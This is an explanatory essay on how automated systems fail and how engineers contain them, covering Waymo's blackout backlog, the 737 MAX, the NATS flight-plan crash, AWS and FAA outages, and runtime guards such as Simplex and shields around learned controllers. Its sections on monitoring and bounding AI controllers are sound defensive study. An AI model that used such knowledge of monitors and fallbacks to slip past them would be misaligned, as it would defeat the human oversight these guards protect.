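Remote help can run out quickly. Suppose 800 cars each normally send one request every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Twenty staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour and receive 400, so they are busy a third of the time and a car rarely waits. If requests more than tripled, the staff could not keep up.

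Then the lights go out and each car sends six requests an hour:

requests: 800 × 6 = 4,800 an hour

answers: 20 × 60 = 1,200 an hour

growth of the backlog: 4,800 − 1,200 = 3,600 an hour

After ten minutes at that rate, 600 requests are waiting. The staff answer 20 a minute, so the next car to send a request will wait half an hour.

The backlog grows more slowly as cars stop, because a stopped car doesn't reach another junction and so sends no new requests. The backlog levels off when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the staff can answer. Each moving car sends a request every ten minutes, so this happens when 200 cars are moving and sending 20 requests a minute, while the other 600 are stopped. At that point, each car drives for ten minutes, then waits for 30. Half the fleet would be stationary after about 11 minutes.

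Nobody in this example does anything wrong. A manager who looked at a year of ordinary days would see staff idle two-thirds of the time and might cut their number. On those days the cars' requests are largely independent, so a busy hour for one car is usually a quiet hour for others, but a blackout causes all the cars to send requests at once.

Waymo wouldn't tell the city how many cars it has for each remote assistant, so the real ratio is uncertain. At the March hearing, it put the number of assistants at about 70, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Cyprus Mail, carrying a Reuters report from December, put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars across several cities. That is about 36 cars for each assistant, or more if the 70 work in shifts.

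### Keeping people ready

To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or in a simulator if that was too risky. As the Air France crew's experience shows, training has to cover the kind of failure that operators will face, and no one can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. She therefore wanted operators to practise general ways of solving problems as well as fixed responses. She also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The most successful systems may need the most operator training, because they seldom fail and so give operators the least practice.

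That conclusion is awkward for an owner who automated to save wages. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the criticism to the standard remedies, including training and procedures, which they think can also make a problem worse. A thicker manual, for example, gives an operator more to search through during an emergency.

Clear rules for handing over control cost less than training, and the case for them is strong where two instructions can conflict. After the Überlingen collision, crews no longer had to decide which instruction to follow. But such a rule works only if whoever writes it can tell in advance which side will have better information. This is fairly easy when two aircraft are seconds apart, but much harder when a traffic manager doubts a forecast.

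A rule can also determine when a person takes over. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found that errors by AI agents tend to cluster, so another error is more likely soon after one has occurred. In 78 recorded sessions of AI coding work, a model that used earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that ignored them. In simulation, a policy they trained to switch between human and automatic control did better than leaving either in charge throughout. Their evidence is exploratory, however, and they model the person as a reliable controller to be used sparingly. Bainbridge's objection is that a person who rarely has control may not be reliable when taking it back.

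### More staff or fewer questions

More practice would have done little to help Waymo's assistants, because they had too many requests to answer. In the invented example, the company would need 80 people to keep up, four times its normal staff. It could keep the other 60 on call, but they would have to start within minutes, because half the cars are stuck after 11 minutes. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want fleets above a certain size to need extra permits.

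Taking cars off the road reduces demand, but the cut has to be large. In the example, 200 cars would still be standing still with 400 on the road, and the wait disappears only when about 200 remain. Recalled cars also have to drive home through the same dark junctions, so telling them to park where they are may work better. Waymo did some of both. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should let it act sooner than it did that evening.

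The most direct remedy is for the cars to request help less often. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and its product director told the March hearing that cars there don't need to contact remote assistance at traffic lights that are out (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the invented example, cutting requests from six an hour to one and a half would do as much as hiring 60 people.

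The cars lose a safety check in exchange. Suppose a car that doesn't ask for help misjudges one dark junction in 10,000, and an assistant would have caught half of those mistakes. Over 7,000 crossings, the check would prevent about a third of one mistake. That might be worth a few seconds' delay at each junction, but probably not a blocked ambulance. The real error rate could be much higher, and Waymo hasn't published one, so outsiders can't judge whether its cars ask for help too often or too rarely.

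An automatic fallback also has to leave the process in a safe state. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, which seems to be true of one stopped car but not of hundreds stopped in junctions. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a sufficiently safe state when a car can't continue. He says a car waiting for remote help should either keep moving safely or reach such a state.

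A car could, for instance, cross the junction when it is clear and park at the kerb if no answer arrives within 30 seconds. It would need to be able to do this without a message from the company. Koopman worries that an earthquake could cut the mobile network along with the power, leaving a car unable to ask for help or learn that it was in a blackout.

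## How one fault becomes a system-wide failure

The earthquake that Koopman worries about would produce a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason. Between 2018 and 2026, small faults grew into large failures in an airliner, a flight-planning computer, a fleet of driverless taxis, a cloud database and the network behind US air traffic control. Some of these systems had backups, which helped less than their designers expected.

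### What a backup is worth

Suppose a railway has two separate channels for stopping a train, and either one is enough. Each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose 10 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a power cut or a wrong setting that someone copied to both. Engineers call this share beta (β). If p is the chance that one channel fails, then:

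chance that both fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

= 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

The channels now fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as before. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the shared causes, so adding a third channel exposed to the same causes would leave the rate at about once in 10,000. Three independent channels would fail together once in a billion demands. Cutting the shared portion from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce joint failures of the two channels to about one in 91,000 demands.

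Beta is hard to measure in advance because joint failures are rare, and engineers often discover the connection only when one happens.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the air. But the software that relied most on these sensors used only one at a time.

Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose even more when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal surface at the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack gets too high.

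On 28 October 2018, technicians in Bali fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement left-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), MCAS kept pushing the nose down on that evening's flight to Jakarta. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the tail's electric motor and adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. They left this out of their written report, and the technicians who worked on the aircraft overnight did not replace the sensor.

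The aircraft took off again the next morning as flight 610. The false reading immediately set off a stall warning on the captain's side, and his airspeed and altitude displays showed different values from the co-pilot's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS started. Each activation could tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. A pilot could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot released it if the measured angle was still too steep. If the pilot reversed only one degree each time, the tail would be three degrees out of position after two full activations.

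The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the co-pilot, who made shorter corrections. About 11 minutes after take-off, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

As at Fort Totten, the software followed its rules but acted on a false measurement. Boeing relied on the pilots as the fallback, assuming in its safety analysis that they would recognise the movement and counter it within about three seconds. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that the company had tested pilots' reactions to an unintended MCAS activation without simulating the sensor failure that would cause one, so the pilots didn't have to deal with several other warnings at the same time.

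On 10 March 2019, a false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS, an automated flight-control function, on an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world then grounded the model.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the readings of the two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also activates only once each time the angle gets too steep, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is faulty, but that matters little because a crew can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A function that has to keep running needs at least three sensors, so that the system can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two.

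Voting between sensors also fails if two of them go wrong in the same way. In November 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 froze at almost the same angle during a test flight off Perpignan, France. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found that water had got into them when workers rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier. Because the two sensors' readings matched, the stall protection didn't work when the crew tested it at low altitude. All seven people on board died.

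### A flight plan that stopped two computers

Valid data stopped Britain's flight-planning system on the morning of 28 August 2023, although nothing in the system was broken. NATS, which runs the system, described the sequence of events in a preliminary report that September.

An airline had filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross British airspace. NATS's software received the route in two forms, the shorter list of points that the airline had filed and a fuller list that European flight planners had worked out from it. The software had to extract the British part of the route so that air traffic controllers could use it:

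1. It used the fuller list to identify the points where the flight would enter and leave British airspace.
2. It found the entry point in the airline's list.
3. It looked for the exit point there too, but the airline had left it out, as the rules allow.
4. It therefore tried the points that came after the exit, one by one, until it found a match for the code DVL.

In the fuller list, DVL meant Deauville in Normandy, but the software matched it to an entry in the airline's list with the same code: Devils Lake, North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away. The aircraft would pass Devils Lake hours before reaching Britain, so the software now had a British section of route with its end point before its start point.

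The designers had built the program to stop if it met a situation it couldn't handle, so that it wouldn't pass wrong data to air traffic controllers. When it stopped, the backup computer took over, ran the same software on the same flight plan and stopped as well. Both computers were down within 20 seconds of receiving the plan.

For a fault of this kind, beta is 1, and a second computer adds no protection. The backup would have helped if a disk or a power supply had failed, which is probably what its designers planned for.

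The stored flight plans covered about four hours. After that, staff had to enter plans by hand at roughly 60 an hour, compared with several hundred an hour in normal traffic, so NATS restricted the number of flights. The 2024 final report of an independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority found that people had added to the delay. The engineer who could restart the system fully was on call at home and needed about an hour and a half to reach the site, and NATS didn't ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

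Stopping was defensible because the program couldn't identify the fault, and whatever had corrupted one plan might have corrupted others. But the program could have set this plan aside for a person to check and carried on with the next. Its designers instead treated one unreadable plan as a reason to distrust the whole service. The software had processed about 15 million plans since 2018, and none had contained this combination.

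A natural remedy is to have a different team write the backup's software. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 programs to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, partly because different people find the same parts of a problem difficult. A second team's software might well have handled the Devils Lake plan correctly, so using different software lowers beta, but an engineer can't assume that beta falls to zero.

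### The same software in 3,871 cars

Waymo's driverless taxis share a program, as NATS's two computers did, though the taxis don't back one another up. On 11 April 2026, one drove past ramp closure signs in the Phoenix area and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six incidents in late April, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026).

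Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix, but its cars continued to use freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 18 May, seven of them drove between the cones into lanes under construction there. The company suspended all freeway driving the next day, and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). The recall covers 3,871 vehicles.

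Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives two explanations, either or both of which may apply. The software may fail to recognise the construction zone, or it may give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car might detect the cones correctly and still drive between them to keep clear of a lorry.

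Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Shared software makes such clusters likely. Suppose 200 cars pass each road closure, and one human driver in 1,000 misreads it and drives in. An average of 0.2 cars enter each closure, so about one closure in six is entered, nearly always by a single car. Now suppose the 200 cars are identical and driverless, and one closure in 1,000 has a layout that their software misreads. The average is still 0.2 cars per closure, but all 200 cars enter the closure with that layout and none enter the other 999.

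Road workers at a closure are in much more danger when a stream of cars drives in because of the same fault than when one car does. A crew can jump clear of one car, and someone may then block the gap, but a stream of cars leaves little time for that.

Waymo's restriction in April protected people only in Phoenix, although a fault in one city is evidence about every car that runs the same program. The company may have had reason to think the problem was local, since the Phoenix cars had missed ramp-closure signs, whereas the Bay Area cars later drove between cones.

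The same property makes repairs faster, because Waymo can send new software to the whole fleet without bringing any car into a garage. According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the regulator's data, Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June to detect and avoid closed zones. Two days later, ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) still described the fix as under development, perhaps because it relied on an earlier filing.

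Two other recalls went more smoothly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. As a temporary fix, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. Every affected vehicle had this fix by 20 April, more than two weeks before the date on the recall report (NHTSA, 2026). In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that let cars start moving again while a school bus still had its red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that all the affected cars already had the corrected version.

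A company can update a fleet of self-driving cars faster than any authority could retrain thousands of human drivers. A bad update would spread just as fast, though. The company can limit the damage by sending each update to a few cars first, but then the rest of the fleet drives for longer with the fault that the update was meant to fix.

### Two automatic processes at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power from its data centres, and many of its services in northern Virginia depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find the database through the Domain Name System, which converts a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Those machines change constantly, so AWS automated the updating of their addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies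 run in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one breaks down.

On the night of 19 October 2025, two of the Enactors interfered with each other. The summary that AWS published afterwards gives this sequence, with the labels A and B added here:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran unusually slowly.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote several newer plans, and Enactor B applied the latest.
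3. Enactor A reached the main DynamoDB address and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. Enactor B finished its work and began a routine clean-up, deleting plans that were many versions old. One of them was the plan that A had just put into use.

The deletion left the database's name with no addresses. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from making further changes, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

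Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. Both Enactors carried out their instructions, and the database would have stayed online if either had been running alone. AWS had installed three Enactors to guard against a breakdown, which made it possible for two of them to interfere with each other.

Customers had trouble connecting to DynamoDB from 11:48 pm Pacific time until 2:40 am, but the disruption continued into the next afternoon. A system that manages AWS's rented servers relies on DynamoDB to stay in regular contact with each physical machine, and it lost many of those contacts during the failure. When the database recovered, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to hold back new work and restart parts of the system before it caught up.

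Two other automatic processes then interfered with each other. One put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, and the other tested servers and withdrew any that failed. The testing process repeatedly withdrew healthy equipment and put it back, which reduced the capacity available to customers until engineers switched off the automatic withdrawals at 9:36 am. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition.

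### Looking for unsafe commands

Checking how often each part of AWS's system breaks would have missed this failure, because it didn't require a broken part. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who helped run the 27-program experiment, developed a method for finding such problems called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which nothing keeps the system within its safe limits, whether or not a component has failed.

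Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the STPA method to systems that contain AI. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths or a long outage, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including the people and the organisation. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe and then what could cause it to be given in that way.

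A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it does harm in the circumstances, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it stops too soon or goes on too long. At AWS the loss would be a long outage and the hazard a database name without working addresses. The Enactors give two important commands:

| How the command is unsafe | "Use this plan" | "Delete this plan" |
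|---|---|---|
| It is missing | Customers go to machines that have left service | Old plans accumulate |
| It does harm in the circumstances | An old plan replaces a newer one | The plan in use disappears |
| Its timing or order is wrong | The plan is current at the check but old when it takes effect | The deletion follows another Enactor's late change |
| It stops too soon | Only some of the addresses change | Part of an old plan remains |

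The table suggests that an Enactor should compare the plans' ages at the moment it makes the change, and that it should never delete the plan in use. Either rule would have prevented the empty address list.

Such a table is much easier to fill in after an accident than before. STPA prompts the analyst to ask what happens if a deletion follows a late change, but someone still has to think of the answer and take it seriously. The method also produces no probabilities, so it doesn't show which of fifty unsafe commands deserves attention first. An engineer would use it together with failure-rate calculations.

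Barrett and colleagues think traditional methods suit systems with fixed, predictable behaviour but are often insufficient for AI, because an AI system can do exactly what it was trained to do and still create a hazard. They analyse only a simple arrangement and leave systems with several AI agents for later work, though three Enactors running at once are already closer to the latter.

### A network beneath 17 control centres

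On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, radar data and radio contact became unreliable for air traffic controllers in much of the United States. The problem was in the telecommunications network that connects the control centres to distant radars and antennas. According to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*, the network's routers carry radio signals to the right antenna for transmission to aircraft and bring the pilots' replies back.

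The times below are Eastern and come from ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026). The account of the October visit comes from testimony by FAA administrator Bryan Bedford, reported in Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October | A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tries and fails to install new equipment at El Dorado, Arkansas |
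| 13 November | The technician returns and tries again |
| 3:36 pm | Radar and communications become unstable |
| 3:54 pm | The FAA forbids all departures nationwide |
| 8:15 pm | Departures resume |

The older equipment on the network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk. This load was enough to make it unstable, and the instability reached 17 of the 22 en-route centres and several of the facilities that handle aircraft near airports.

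Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later described a "loop of data". In general, a loop can turn a few messages into a flood if routers broadcast them. Suppose each router has three connections and sends a copy of every incoming message through the other two. If the connections form loops, the copies come back and the routers copy them again. One message becomes two, then four, and after 20 rounds more than a million. Network engineers normally prevent this by blocking some connections or discarding messages that have passed through too many routers.

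About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures. Grounding other aircraft was a fail-safe response, but it did not help the flights already under way. Air traffic controllers landed those flights safely using some radar feeds and radio frequencies that had kept working throughout.

The FAA counted about 12,462 flights cancelled by airlines and other operators that day, but says the ground stop didn't cause all of them. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* also gives a lower figure of 9,132, from the tracking service FlightAware. Over three days, cancellations passed 18,000 and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

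The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. As a precaution, the FAA switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices elsewhere.

### Four explanations

By early December, the organisations involved had given four different accounts of the cause:

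| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| L3Harris, 30 November | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
| Antonio Neri, head of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the device | It worked as L3Harris had configured it, with a broadcasting feature switched on that it didn't need |
| Bedford, 1 December | A fault in the fibre line kept the technician from configuring the router properly, and he forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on the backup copper line |
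| Duffy, 2 December | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and didn't monitor the network adequately |

AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports Neri's remarks, including his statement that the device wasn't strictly a router. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy told senators the equipment had no defect.

These accounts could all be partly true. A faulty line might have led the technician to leave the device in a bad configuration, and the older routers might then have responded badly to its broadcasts. The accounts mainly differ over who was at fault, and each organisation has an interest in the answer. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer for a software change, while Duffy's version implies that L3Harris needs closer supervision.

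None of the four suggested triggers explains by itself why work at one remote radio site could disrupt 17 control centres. Any of them would have been a local nuisance if the network had confined the flood to Arkansas. The FAA hadn't expected it to spread. Duffy said his department had thought work at El Dorado would have "limited to no impact" on the national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. That is why technicians were working there on a busy Friday afternoon.

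Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had caused so much trouble after 68 others had gone ahead without incident. Those installations were reassuring about ordinary conditions, but they may never have involved both a faulty main line and a device that could flood the backup. An FAA outage in 2009, which delayed 820 flights, had been an earlier warning (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router that a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, had misconfigured.

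The failure came three days after the FAA extended its SMART planning software to the whole country, so people suspected a connection. On the first evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or a rogue AI system, though investigators had not yet ruled out either, according to Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop*. Transportation and FAA officials said the next day that SMART had played no part, as did its maker, according to NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*. All four later explanations concern network equipment and the people who installed it. Replacing the air traffic controllers with software wouldn't have kept flights moving, because the software would have needed the same radar data.

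The logs from the failed installation might settle some of the disagreement. Duffy told senators that L3Harris had refused to hand them over, while the company said FAA officials had begun reading them at its headquarters on 14 November. After the hearing, his department asked its inspector general to investigate how L3Harris had tested, installed and monitored the equipment, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Duffy also requested an audit of the FAA's supervision of the company.

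## Keeping a controller inside safe limits

Engineers can't check every response of a large learned controller, but they can surround it with simpler equipment that limits what it does, and verify that equipment. The conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet works this way. Its task is fairly easy, because two conflicting greens are dangerous as soon as they appear and the monitor can switch the signals to flashing red at any time. A safety system on a train or an aircraft has to act earlier, while everything still looks normal.

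### Checking an answer instead of trusting it

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can verify it. Suppose they also have a much faster program that is too complicated to verify. They let it rearrange the list but not add, remove or change any item. A verified checker then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

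Bubble sort may need 499,500 comparisons to sort a list of 1,000 items, while the checker needs 999. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and it would still be correct if a person did the sorting instead.

A command to a machine is harder to check. Whether opening a throttle by 3 per cent is correct depends on what happens next, so nobody can say in advance. Sha's method instead checks whether the process could still be recovered after the command. It rejects the command if recovery might not be possible and otherwise allows it, even if it isn't the best one.

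### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, Sha published the Simplex architecture, a design based on this idea. A high-performance controller runs the process most of the time, and it can contain a neural network or other components that nobody can verify. A second, simpler controller gives up some performance for stability. A monitor switches to this safe controller before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the safe controller, and make sure that a fault in the high-performance controller can't corrupt or delay either of them.

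Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

He also had an economic argument, which Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises. Sha assumed that a program becomes less reliable as it gets more complex and more reliable as developers put more effort into it:

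reliability = e^(−complexity / effort)

Suppose one team writes a program that works correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the company splits the same effort among three teams, each program works only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). If the programs' faults are independent, a majority vote is right 82 per cent of the time, which is still worse than the single program. A perfect checker that could pick out a correct answer from any of the three would raise the figure to 98 per cent, but this is an upper limit because real checkers aren't perfect. Sha concluded that a simple, reliable core matters more than having many different versions.

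### When a train has to brake

A process can be within its safe limits when it is already too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 mph, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

For a train approaching a stationary one, the monitor can calculate the last moment to switch. If v is the speed, a the braking rate and t the delay before the brakes take hold, then:

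stopping distance = v²/(2a) + vt

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with braking of 1 m/s² and a delay of 1.5 seconds, the stopping distance is 312.5 + 37.5 = 350 metres. The monitor must act before the gap falls to that distance.

It also has to allow for what might happen between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the process could change in that time. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and the high-performance controller might accelerate the train at 0.5 m/s² in between. By the next check the train could be 25 metres closer and need 363 metres to stop, so the monitor should switch at about 389 metres.

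The braking rate is an assumption too. On slippery rails it might fall to 0.7 m/s², and the train would then need 484 metres to stop, so a monitor that switched at 389 metres would be too late.

A train's monitor needs only a gap and a speed. For a process with many variables, engineers can sometimes calculate a region from which the safe controller always recovers, shaped like an ellipsoid with one dimension per variable. According to Foo, chemical plants may have no model precise enough for this, so engineers might have to find the region by experiment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that each system needs its own switching rule, so engineers can't copy one from another plant.

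### Shields for learned controllers

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a "shield", a guard that software can build from a written safety rule and a model of the process. One version removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, as the mask on Interstate 24 does. Another lets the policy choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. Either version can also run during training, so the policy can learn to avoid accidents without having to cause them.

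The shield has to check the effects of an action beyond the next step. Suppose a tank can hold 100 litres, an open valve adds up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. If the valve opens at 97 litres, the tank stays within its limit for the first second, but the total could reach 103 litres by the third. The shield should therefore allow the valve to open only at 94 litres or below.

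Software can find such limits by working backwards. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state in which every available action might lead to a marked one. It repeats the second step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield forbids any action that might lead to a marked state.

Sometimes every action carries some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulated world in which a learner must cross a slippery floor beside lava. The software calculates the lowest achievable probability of ending up in the lava, and the developer sets the maximum risk the shield will allow. The software can generate the model automatically and compute the shield once, before training, because the simulated world's rules are known exactly. A city would have to model its own drivers, and the shield's guarantee would fail if they did something the model left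 out.

### Guards on aircraft

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier. In this example, the pilot was the controller that nobody could verify, and the automatic system took over from him.

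*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, turns this arrangement into requirements, mainly for drones. It uses the term "run-time assurance" because the protection operates during the flight instead of relying only on checks made beforehand. The standard adds an input manager to Sha's three parts to check data before the monitor uses it. It also sets an inner limit that triggers the fallback when crossed, and an outer limit beyond which the protection has failed. If the fallback can't bring the aircraft back inside the inner limit, the aircraft may keep flying safely between the two.

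Designers also have to work out where the protection applies. The aircraft is protected only where the monitor can detect the problem and the fallback can correct it. For example, a ground-avoidance system might have a terrain map for one region and a pull-up that works only above a certain speed. It would not protect an aircraft that is outside that region or flying too slowly.

If a guard doesn't depend on how the main controller works, developers can replace that controller without verifying the guard again. This helps considerably with learned controllers, which developers retrain often. But ASTM warns against using a guard to make up for a badly designed controller.

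### Cooling Google's data centres

Google handed over the cooling of its data centres in stages. From 2016 a machine-learning system recommended settings for the fans, pumps and other equipment, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40 per cent in the cooling systems. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could make the changes itself.

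*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that by August 2018 was controlling the cooling in several data centres under the operators' supervision. Every five minutes the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards any combination whose predicted effect is too uncertain, checks the best remaining one against safety limits set by the operators, and sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits. Operators can return control to the old fixed rules at any time.

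The company also kept the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. Gasparik and colleagues report that savings rose from 12 per cent to around 30 per cent over nine months, and they credit the additional data. But the savings were measured against historical performance, and one operator praised the system's use of cold winter weather, so the season may have helped. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such figures aren't always comparable and may not indicate what another operator would save.

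A later study, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), made a better comparison, using a similar system on a university campus and in a mixed-use commercial building. For three months at each site, the researchers alternated daily between the learned controller and the existing fixed rules, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the commercial building.

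It had to obey 59 limits on its commands and 24 on their results, such as temperatures. The team could guarantee the first kind, because software can compare a command with a limit directly. Keeping to the second kind depended on a learned prediction, so they added a margin for uncertainty:

predicted value + α × spread of predictions ≤ limit

The spread comes from several neural networks that independently predict the same quantity. Suppose the water must stay below 8°C and α is 2. If a command has a predicted temperature of 7.5°C and a spread of 0.2°C, the result is 7.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 7.9°C, and the command passes. If the spread is 0.4°C, the result is 8.3°C, and the controller discards the command.

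This works only if the prediction is sound. Luo and colleagues found that early versions made predictions from the current state alone, without using the commands. The old rules had nearly always given the same commands, so the training data contained little evidence of what other commands would do. The team found the fault by testing whether predictions changed as engineers expected, for instance when a second chiller came on at low demand. A guard like this is therefore much harder to verify than Sha's checker.

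### Bad readings and false alarms

A verified monitor still depends on its sensors. Suppose the train's monitor switches at a measured gap of 350 metres, but the true gap is 300. The brakes come on as designed, but the train still hits the one ahead at 10 m/s. Bad sensor readings also contributed to the Fort Totten collision and the 737 MAX crashes, and the MAX's MCAS software was itself a kind of guard.

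Checking inputs helps catch obvious errors. The ASTM standard gives the example of a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees, which the input manager should reject. A heading wrong by 30 degrees would pass that test, so the standard also calls for comparing measurements with one another. Even that comparison may miss an error that grows slowly. In the cooling trials, temperature sensors drifted and then jumped when someone recalibrated them.

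Wider margins protect against small errors but reduce performance. A railway could always assume slippery rails and switch at 484 metres instead of 350. At 25 m/s, that adds about five seconds to the gap between trains, which would cut capacity by nearly 6 per cent on a line with a train every 90 seconds. In a building, a learned controller that saves 12 per cent of the energy while running would save only 9 per cent overall if the guard handed control to the old rules a quarter of the time.

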